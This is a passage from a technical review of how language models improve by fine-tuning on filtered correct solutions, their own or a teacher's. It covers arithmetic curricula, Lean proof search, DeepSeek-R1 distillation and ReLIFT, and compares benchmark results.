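With the sheet in its prompt, the untrained model answered 98.3% of these questions. RFT transferred much of that ability into the weights, including uses of the rules that no training question had required. Removing the sheet from the prompts before training was essential. When Xu left it in, the model could not answer any of the basic questions without it.

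Adding worked solutions shortened the training texts, but what the model learned carried over less well to other kinds of question. The two trained models did equally well on the kind of question they had practised, but the one trained with worked solutions did less than half as well on questions about two periods in a row. Most of its answers referred to a worked solution or a sheet that was no longer there. Part of the gap comes from the amount of training, because shorter texts contain fewer tokens. On a separate set of two-period questions, four more training passes reduced the gap from 24 to 16 points. With a second, independent set of samples, they reduced it from 15 to 6 points, which could be chance.

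Training on the rules also had side effects. Twelve test questions asked about a part of the battery whose behavior the rules do not cover, so the correct response was that the answer cannot be determined. Before training, the model gave that response to 4 of the 12. After six passes on the sheet-only solutions, it gave that response to none of them in either training run, and usually applied a learned or familiar rule instead. On 24 professional questions that tested whether it had kept its earlier knowledge, its score fell from 22 to 18 in one run and to 21 in the other. Both tests are small, and only the first effect was equally large in both runs.

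Similar problems arise when the prompt contains the answer to an ordinary math problem. Xu cites an experiment by Jungseob Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions. If the model had been shown the answers and told to reach them when writing those solutions, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 16.2 points lower than if it had not. When it was shown the answers with a neutral instruction, the loss was about one point. The damage seems to come mainly from telling the model to reach a given result, which is close to what STaR does. STaR's hints helped GPT-J, a weak model that wrote short explanations. They may harm a model that already reasons at length, because a solution written towards a known answer leaves out the trying and checking that the model needs when it doesn't know the answer.

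Extra information in the prompt helps only if the model can use it. Xu also tested Qwen3-1.7B but did not train it, because it failed all eight questions of one two-period type even with the rule sheet in the prompt.

### Longer sums, round by round

The strongest evidence that training on its own samples can take a model far beyond its starting point comes from arithmetic. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, once each at temperature zero, and then trained on its own answers and all the earlier data. After enough rounds, it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

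The model wrote these sums starting from the last digit, so it produced each digit right after the carry it depends on. On the harder tasks in the table, the procedure worked only with a filter.

| Task | Correct examples at the start | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | up to 16 digits | none | near-perfect at 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | up to 10 digits | none | perfect beyond 120 digits |
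| Addition, normal order | up to 10 digits | length | over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | up to 5 × 5 digits | length and agreement | near-perfect at 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path in a maze | up to 9 moves | agreement | paths of up to 30 moves |

Neither filter checks answers against the correct one, so this is not RFT in the strict sense. The length filter discards answers that are much shorter than the longest in their batch. It works because a model tends to drop digits or skip steps on problems longer than those it was trained on. The agreement filter uses several models trained from different random starting points and keeps an answer only if most or all of them give it. It works because the models rarely give the same wrong answer to a long multiplication. On 5-by-6-digit products, five models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that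 at least four of them shared were right 93.3% of the time.

Without a filter, small errors can build up from round to round until the model fails entirely, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Wrong answers at one length make the model less accurate at the next, so the following training set contains more wrong answers. If each step to a new length multiplied accuracy by 0.99, accuracy would be 43% after the 84 steps from 16 to 100 digits. With a filter that removed nine tenths of the new errors, it would be 92%. When the model was trained on multiplication without a filter, its accuracy at multiplying two 6-digit numbers was still only 13.7% after seven rounds.

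In practice, avalanches are more abrupt than this calculation implies. When Lee and colleagues planted errors in the training data, the model's accuracy held up to a certain amount of error and then collapsed. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5. Dropped digits and last digits that were off by one did more damage than random numbers, probably because the model already tends to make those mistakes. The model also memorized its mistakes, and with further training it became less accurate on the sums it had got wrong. It could still progress to longer sums as long as such cases were rare.

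In the maze task, checking that every move follows an open passage worked much better than checking only that the path ends in the right place. Checking only the final answer to a math problem is like the weaker maze check, because it doesn't test whether each step is valid.

### Can the same method reach harder math problems?

Each longer sum repeats a step the model already knows. The new information in each round is a set of slightly harder problems, and the model learns from its own answers to carry out the familiar step at greater length. Lee and colleagues tested one temperature-zero answer per problem, so they did not measure how often the starting model would solve a 100-digit sum in many attempts. The odds would be poor, since a model that got each digit right 90% of the time, independently, would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Under the definition used here, the result is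 very probably expansion, even though it comes from extending a known procedure.

Mathematics benchmarks lack several of the conditions that made this possible. A harder contest problem usually needs a different idea, and no measure as simple as the number of digits ranks contest problems by difficulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that defining difficulty in mathematics remains an open question. Their method also failed on raw multiplication problems, where the model had to give the product without written steps, because the model generalized too poorly to longer numbers.

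The filters are weaker on mathematics as well. In one of the maze experiments, over 99.7% of the answers that passed the agreement filter were correct. When Xu, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its most common answers to math problems, only 70% to 81% of those answers were correct. Errors at that rate could compound rapidly within a few rounds. Checking against known answers removes wrong answers but still lets through solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

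Earlier results on word problems and contest problems also give no sign that success on ordinary math problems spreads to much harder ones in the way that success on short sums spreads to longer ones. GPT-J learned to do longer and longer sums but never solved most of the GSM8K training problems, and training on easier problems barely helped Qwen3-8B with the hardest AIME problems. The GSM8K and AIME runs did not order their problems by difficulty, so they do not directly test a curriculum.

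A finite benchmark also runs out of problems at the right level. A second model can instead generate new theorems slightly harder than those the first can prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that the number of provable theorems can then grow exponentially from round to round. They assume, among other things, that theorems form a well-connected network in which any model of the kind they study succeeds about equally often on neighboring theorems. Like the theory of easy-to-hard curricula, their result therefore assumes transfer between problems without proving it. They also note that the second model can drift towards theorems that are merely more complicated, such as ever longer arithmetic.

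### When the next level is too far away

Solving easier problems does not always help a model solve harder ones, as Lorup (2026) found in *Openhagen Worlds*, using 27 families of puzzles and simulated experiments. In each, a model chooses experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer, which a program checks. Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model in several rounds on its own successful attempts and a limited share of successes from two stronger models. On the 12 main families used in training, its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%.

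Of the 15 main families, three were kept out of training. The untrained model had some success on ten of the 15, and training raised its success rate on all ten, by 1 to 48 percentage points. On each of the other five, it gained at most one success in the whole test. The largest gain came mostly from better formatting, because the untrained model had ended 59% of its attempts at that family with an invalid action. One of the five families without initial success was among those kept out of training, so its lack of progress is weak evidence about the effect of missing samples. The other four probably made little or no progress because the model never succeeded at the tested levels, so none of its own attempts there entered the training set.

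One of the four is rule induction, where the model has to discover a hidden rule by asking which triples of numbers satisfy it. Lorup included this family's easier entry levels in training to give the model its first successes. By the last round, the model succeeded in three quarters of its attempts at the entry levels and in none at the harder levels used for testing. In Lee and colleagues' addition task, each new level was one digit longer. In rule induction, the gap between the entry levels and the harder ones was evidently too wide, or the harder rules required something that the easy ones did not teach.

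In a shorter run, Lorup trained Qwen3.8-27B only on its own successes. This model started higher, but after two rounds it had gained just 1.9 points on the 12 trained families, which could be chance. On the three families kept out of training, its success rate rose from 39% to 51%, but nearly all of that gain came from one family. The model did not improve on another family even though it had solved 14 of the 72 test cases there before training, so some initial success does not guarantee a gain.

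### Search with a proof checker

In formal mathematics, a model can get feedback before it finishes a proof. It writes the proof in a language such as Lean, as a series of commands called tactics. A tactic can simplify an expression, apply a known theorem or split a goal into cases. After each one, Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved. A search program can therefore try several tactics at each point, drop the invalid ones and return to an earlier point when an approach fails.

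Suppose a proof needs ten tactics and the model proposes the right one 20% of the time at each step. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10 million attempts. If Lean could immediately check whether a tactic was right, the model would need five tries per step on average, or 50 in total. But Lean only checks whether a tactic is valid, and a valid tactic may not lead to a proof. The amount of search needed is somewhere between these extremes.

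*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a dead end. The task is to prove that a sum of terms u × log(u/v) − u + v is never negative for positive u and v. One valid tactic splits off the sum of the v terms. The remaining sum can be negative (for u = v = 1, each term is −1), so the prover can no longer finish the proof by showing that each part is nonnegative.

Expert iteration uses search to produce training data. The prover searches for proofs of many theorems, and Lean confirms the ones it finds. The new information comes from Lean's feedback on individual steps, which lets the search program abandon failed branches. Training the model on the tactics from the successful proofs then makes it more likely to propose steps that search had to find by trial and error.

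Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, applied expert iteration on a very large scale. Their system, BFS-Prover-V2, worked on about 3 million formal statements, most of which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics, and ran about 10 million searches in each round. They excluded two kinds of successful tactics from training: those the model already gave a very high probability, because it had little to learn from them, and those it gave the lowest probability, which were often needlessly elaborate. Excluding the low-probability tactics makes training more stable, but it may also discard some of the genuinely new tactics that search finds.

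Even so, progress stalled repeatedly. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the model settling into a fixed style of proof, which made it less likely to discover others. To fix this, they had the current prover solve all the earlier problems again, which often gave shorter proofs, and kept only the most informative steps. They then trained a fresh copy of the general pre-trained model on this smaller set. The new prover did worse at first but passed the old peak after a few more rounds. Each stalled run ended at the restart, so we can't tell how much it would have gained by continuing.

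### Gains in a new area of mathematics

Li and colleagues adapted the 7-billion-parameter BFS-Prover-V2, trained mainly on competition problems, to the mathematics of optimization. They tested it on OptBench, a set of 400 undergraduate-level theorems. Training directly on formal versions of textbook proofs made the prover worse. They attribute this to a mismatch in style, in which the model picked up textbook tactics that were valid but did not advance its own proofs.

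Two rounds of expert iteration worked much better. The share of theorems proved rose from 13.25% to 28.75% with one search per theorem, and from 32% to 50% with up to 32 searches. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Besides the model's own output, the training data included material from formalized textbooks on real and convex analysis and about 7,000 translated problems, which contained definitions the prover had rarely seen. Part of the gain may come from this added material.

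These results go beyond sharpening at the tested budget. The original prover solved 128 of the 400 theorems within 32 searches, and the trained one solved 200, so at least 72 were new. But 32 searches is a small budget. The original prover solved 53 theorems with one search and 128 with 32, so with more searches it would probably have solved some of the new ones too.

The finished model also had further training on comparisons between good and bad tactics. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems close to the prover's earlier training, it did slightly better with one search per problem and no better with 32. On ProofNet, a broader set of undergraduate theorems, it solved 49 problems with 32 searches each, up from 42. The gains with 32 searches therefore appeared in areas where the prover had more left to learn.

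### What search solves and what the model has learned

All these scores come from a model combined with search. OptProver's pass@1 of 28.75% is the share of problems solved with one tree search, which can test many alternative steps and abandon most of them. It doesn't measure how often the model would write a correct proof from start to finish without search.

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search with the same budget before and after training, so the improvement still has to come from the model. The trained model proposes better steps, so search finds a proof more often. To measure what the model can do alone, one would have it write one tactic after another with no second tries, before and after training, on the theorems that only search had solved. Completing those proofs after training would show that the model had learned to prove them without search, whereas if it still needed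 search, training would have strengthened only the combined system.

A system's best score can also include help that the prover never learns from. BFS-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters proves 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems through search. It proves 95.1% when, at test time, a general model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) first breaks each theorem into smaller claims for it to prove.

Lean's own automation also completes parts of some proofs. Xin and colleagues' prover solved one 1984 AIME problem with a single tactic, which tells Lean to simplify the goal using the two given facts, so the model only had to choose the right command and needed no chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes the whole proof at once, produced a proof of the same statement that was more than 2,000 lines long.

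## Correct solutions from another model

With hints, easier problems and search, the model being trained still writes the solutions. In teacher-sample RFT, another model writes them, so the student's pass rate no longer determines which problems enter the training set. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a teacher solves it half the time. The chance that eight attempts include a correct solution is 0.08% for the student and 99.6% for the teacher.

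### Training on improbable text

Let t(y | x) be the probability that the teacher writes solution y to problem x, and p_T the teacher's pass rate. A student that perfectly fits an unlimited number of the teacher's correct solutions ends up at

π(y | x) = t(y | x) / p_T if y is correct, and 0 if y is wrong

The student's original distribution does not appear in this formula, so the support argument does not apply. That argument depends on sampling from the model being trained, but here the updates favor whatever the teacher generated.

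Improbable tokens get the largest updates. One step of fine-tuning raises the score of each training token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student currently gives it. Suppose a teacher's solution has 200 tokens, and the student gives 195 of them a probability of 98% and the other five a probability of 1%. The student would write this exact text about once in 500 billion attempts, yet the five improbable tokens receive more than half of the total increase in scores. If those tokens introduce the idea that solves the problem, the student learns it, but if they are only the teacher's turns of phrase, much of the training goes into copying a style.

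In own-sample RFT, raising the average log-probability of the training solutions must raise the pass rate, because the lower bound that links the two is exact at the start. With a teacher's solutions, the bound still holds but starts too low to guarantee that the pass rate will rise. Suppose the student solves a problem by path A in 60% of its attempts and by path B in 0.01%, and the teacher only uses B. Partway through training, the student might take A 10% of the time and B 30% of the time. B has become 3,000 times as common, but the pass rate has fallen from 60% to 40%. Further training on this problem would repair the loss, but the loss may remain on problems outside the training set.

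### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best-known case is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek drew several solutions each from an intermediate version of R1, after one stage of reinforcement learning, and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with rules and others by having its general model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the solution with a reference answer. It also removed solutions that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs. The mathematical solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens.

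The students went through fine-tuning only, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek also applied RLVR directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt (%) | AIME 2024, majority of 64 (%) | 500 MATH problems, one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
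| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, 32B, RLVR only | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 |

The distilled 32B model beat the RLVR-trained one by nearly 26 points on AIME and by 17 on a set of programming problems. Even with majority voting over 64 attempts, the RLVR model was right less often than the distilled model was in a single attempt. Training the student by distillation also takes much less compute, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

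DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples in building R1 itself, but they came from an earlier version of that model and made little difference. Accuracy on hard programming problems rose from 30.4% to 33.2% during this stage, and accuracy on medium ones hardly changed. The samples therefore helped far more when the model being trained could not yet have written them.

Yue and colleagues tested whether distillation also enlarges the solvable set by comparing the distilled 7B model with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with a version of that base trained by RLVR. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead of its base at every k they tested, unlike the RLVR-trained models in their study. They conclude that the teacher introduced new ways of reasoning. The curves are good evidence that the solvable set grew at the tested budgets, but they don't show which part of the 800,000 samples was responsible.

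### Style of reasoning or new knowledge

A teacher's solution shows how to work through a problem, for example by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. It can also contain facts and techniques that the student doesn't know. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the effect of learning the teacher's way of working from that of learning new knowledge. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 256 times and dropped the problems it never solved. For each remaining problem, they took up to four correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team, and fine-tuned the small model on them. They reasoned that the small model could learn the teacher's way of working but no new knowledge, since it could already solve every problem in the set.

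The style-only student's accuracy on 500 MATH test problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model overtook it with many attempts per problem, as with RLVR. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On AIME 2025, the distilled model solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 17 (56.7%) and no more with 512 attempts.

The style-only student also never solved 7 of the 18 hard test problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student never solved 2 of them. If the 18 problems were spread evenly over one to four successes, an unchanged model would miss two or three by chance in a second round of 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student therefore shows no sign of a loss, but the style-only student probably became less able to solve these problems.

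Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands what a model can solve only if it brings in new knowledge, but their experiment gives limited support for this. The base model solved 97.2% of the training problems at least once, so the rule meant to keep out new knowledge removed only about 210 of the 7,500. Putting those back would hardly have made the style-only student match DeepSeek's, which learned from a different teacher, at least 27 times as many samples, and a far wider range of problems. Any of these differences could explain the result. The rule also probably let in some new knowledge, because a base model that reaches the right answer once in 256 attempts may have guessed or used a different method from the teacher's.

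There is also evidence against the strict version of the claim. In Xu, Yan and colleagues' teacher runs, the student trained on fewer than 800 solutions, mostly to problems it could already solve, yet each run improved its results on 8 to 11 of the 22 AIME problems that it had rarely or never solved. A sharper test would train two students on the same number of solutions from one teacher, giving one student only problems it sometimes solves and the other only problems it never solves.

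### A teacher with no wider reach

Kim and colleagues also compared solutions from the base model, again Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with solutions from a version further trained with RLVR on the same MATH training problems. Each model generated 256 solutions per problem, and the researchers kept up to eight correct ones for fine-tuning.

| Model fine-tuned | Source of the solutions | Training problems (%) | Test problems (%) |
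|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no fine-tuning | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Base | itself | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Base | RLVR version | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| RLVR version | no fine-tuning | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| RLVR version | itself | 84.4 | 74.4 |

The base model gained 0.8 points on the test from fine-tuning on its own solutions and 11.6 from fine-tuning on those of the RLVR version. Both sets of solutions covered the same problems, passed the same check and had the same limit on solutions per problem, so correctness can't explain the difference. Formatting probably doesn't either, because the checker must have been able to read the base model's correct solutions too.

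The larger gain also did not require a teacher that could solve more problems. Within 256 attempts, the RLVR version solved 97.0% of the test problems and the base model solved 97.2%. The student therefore mostly became more reliable on problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts, which is sharpening. Another model seems able to acquire the result of the RLVR version's long training through ordinary fine-tuning on that version's solutions.

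Kim and colleagues go further and infer that RLVR produced good responses that were absent from the base model's output. The accuracy figures don't establish this, because the base model may have occasionally written similar solutions, but too rarely for them to make up much of its training set. Measuring how probable these solutions are under the base model, as Yue and colleagues did for two AIME problems, would help settle this.

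### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

If a student mainly learns a way of working, it may not matter much whether the teacher's answers are right. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged solutions from a teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, in various ways before training a student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on them. The undamaged set had 4,618 correct solutions, each with long reasoning followed by a clean final write-up. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

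| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| Correct, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct, sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Correct, reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct, reasoning deleted and write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Correct, reasoning steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

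Training only on solutions with wrong answers still produced two thirds of the gain. Most of the remaining difference comes from AIME 2024, where the student trained on correct solutions got three more of the 30 problems right. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain. The shuffled solutions would still pass an answer check, because Li and colleagues left the final write-up intact. The check would reject the solutions with wrong answers, even though those helped this student and the shuffled ones did not.

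When a strong teacher writes a solution thousands of tokens long, one slip can make the answer wrong even though most of the steps may be sound. A student can still learn from such a solution how to test an idea and when to abandon it. The experiment therefore shows that the final answer is a poor measure of what a student can learn from a long solution. It doesn't show that errors are harmless in general, since replacing every digit destroyed the model's ability altogether.

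A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that a solution is useful for training. When Li and colleagues trained the same student on short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it on long solutions from QwQ instead raised its accuracy to 89.2%.

Much of what this student learned was probably how to use its existing abilities better. After training on 17,000 solutions by R1, it solved about as many olympiad problems in a single attempt as the original model did when a perfect checker picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. LoRA, which trained fewer than 5% of the parameters, worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Earlier work had found LoRA weak at teaching knowledge, so Li and colleagues take this result as a sign that long reasoning depends more on structure than on new knowledge.

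### What the filter adds to a teacher's samples

In theory, a teacher's samples move the student towards the teacher on average even without filtering, because the two distributions differ. Filtering only removes the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher is right 90% of the time, 90% of the training set stays the same. When a model trains on its own samples, the average training step is zero without filtering, so the filter alone determines the direction of training.

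Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested filters in *OpenThoughts*, as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training sets. For mathematics, they had R1 write 63,200 solutions, applied a filter and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of those that remained. Fine-tuning on 31,600 solutions chosen at random gave an average of 64.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and using all 63,200 gave 65.6%. Filtering by having a GPT model verify the solutions gave 61.4%, and none of the other filters beat random selection. The standard errors were about one point, so GPT verification was probably worse than random selection.

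These filters relied on another model's judgment, agreement among several solutions, or features such as length, rather than on known answers, so the experiment does not directly test the check that defines RFT. A fallible judge may reject good solutions. Judges and majority votes may also reject more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, which would make the training set easier, as happens in ordinary RFT. Even so, the results make it unlikely that removing R1's errors would have brought a large gain. Guha and colleagues did not filter answers in their final set of 1.2 million examples. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

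The choice of teacher mattered more than any filter. Replacing R1 with QwQ-32B, a later version of the teacher that Li and colleagues used, raised the student's mathematics average from 64.8% to 71.6%. With a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the average was only 49.0%. R1 itself scores higher than QwQ on the benchmarks that Guha and colleagues used, by 23 points on one set of entrance-exam questions, so a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well other models learn from it. QwQ belongs to the same family as the student, so its solutions may be closer to what the student would write, but Guha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

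Weaker teachers can also be worth using because sampling from them takes less compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), written before long reasoning models were common, compared samples from Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. It gave both models the same amount of compute, which allows three samples from the 9B model for each one from the 27B model. For example, if the larger model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts and the smaller one in 10%, ten attempts by the larger model include a correct solution 89% of the time, and thirty by the smaller one 96%. In the experiments, the smaller model's solutions covered more problems and were more varied, but more of them reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Students still generally learned more from them, including the 27B model itself.

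Checking samples against known answers removes more of them when the teacher is weak than when it is R1, because a weak model is wrong more often. Keeping only correct samples therefore helps most when a model trains on its own samples, still helps considerably when they come from a weak teacher, and helps little when they come from a strong teacher that explores and corrects itself at length.

### What a student cannot get from a teacher

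An answer check removes from training any problem that the teacher never solves, as it does in own-sample RFT. R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts, so it would supply no correct solution for about three of the 30. Filtering could in principle make a student more reliable than its teacher, but none of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on AIME.

Some model also has to find the solutions first. Reinforcement learning without any worked solutions raised the accuracy of R1's large base model on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the student models then learned from models trained this way. DeepSeek concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

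Small student models have trouble learning from long solutions, at least when they train on few of them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, fine-tuned Qwen models on 46,000 correct solutions by R1 and compared the results with GRPO on the same problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 49.0% after fine-tuning and 46.9% after GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did better after GRPO, scoring 34.2% compared with 32.6% after fine-tuning.

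Length was part of the small model's problem. On AIME 2024, its attempts averaged 7,925 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so the limit must have cut off most of them. It had learned to write at the teacher's length without reaching an answer within the limit. Even so, it scored higher than the GRPO model on both AIME contests and scored lower mainly on easier tests.

The student's starting point and the amount of data both matter. Li and colleagues found that seven of the eight models they tried improved noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B gained little from 17,000 of R1's solutions. They note that this model solved fewer than 10% of the olympiad problems with eight attempts at each. But DeepSeek's Llama student of the same size reached 50.4% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 samples, so a weak model can still learn from a teacher, though it may need far more examples.

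Imitating a teacher can also make a student lose abilities. In a smaller experiment, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems, once by fine-tuning on R1's solutions and once with GRPO, and tested it on 1,000 others. Fine-tuning helped more than GRPO on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts, but it made the model worse on some easier ones, which GRPO mostly did not. Longer answers and the token limit may account for some of the losses, as they did for Xu, Yan and colleagues' teacher-trained models. Li and colleagues also saw losses outside their training tasks. On school mathematics in several languages, their student's score fell from 42.3% to between 30.1% and 38.7%, depending on the teacher and the training method.

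### Demonstrations only for the hardest problems

These results suggest using a teacher only where the student's own samples fail. ReLIFT, a method by Ma and colleagues, does this within RLVR. The model attempts each problem eight times and learns from the attempts by GRPO. If all eight fail, ReLIFT adds a correct solution by R1 to a buffer. Once the buffer holds 64 solutions, the model takes one step of ordinary fine-tuning on them and then returns to GRPO. The fine-tuning steps come often at first and become rarer as the model improves.

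| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Teacher solutions used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46,000 | 49.0 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | about 8,600 | 50.8 |
| ReLIFT | about 8,600 | 52.6 |
| ReLIFT with solutions to easier problems | same schedule | 45.5 |
| ReLIFT with fine-tuning at fixed intervals | about 8,600 | 49.1 |

The variant with easier problems followed the same fine-tuning schedule but used R1's solutions to problems that the model had solved at least once. Its accuracy was 7 points lower than with the hardest problems and slightly lower than with GRPO alone. The same amount of fine-tuning on R1's solutions therefore helped only when the model had no correct solutions of its own. Fine-tuning on the easier problems may have done harm by pulling the model away from methods that already worked for it.

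RFT could use the same rule without reinforcement learning, by training on the model's own correct solutions where it has them and on a teacher's where all its attempts fail. Ma and colleagues did not test this version, and they report only average accuracy, not pass@k. Their threshold of eight failures is also low. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, so many of the 8,600 solutions were probably for problems the model could already solve occasionally.
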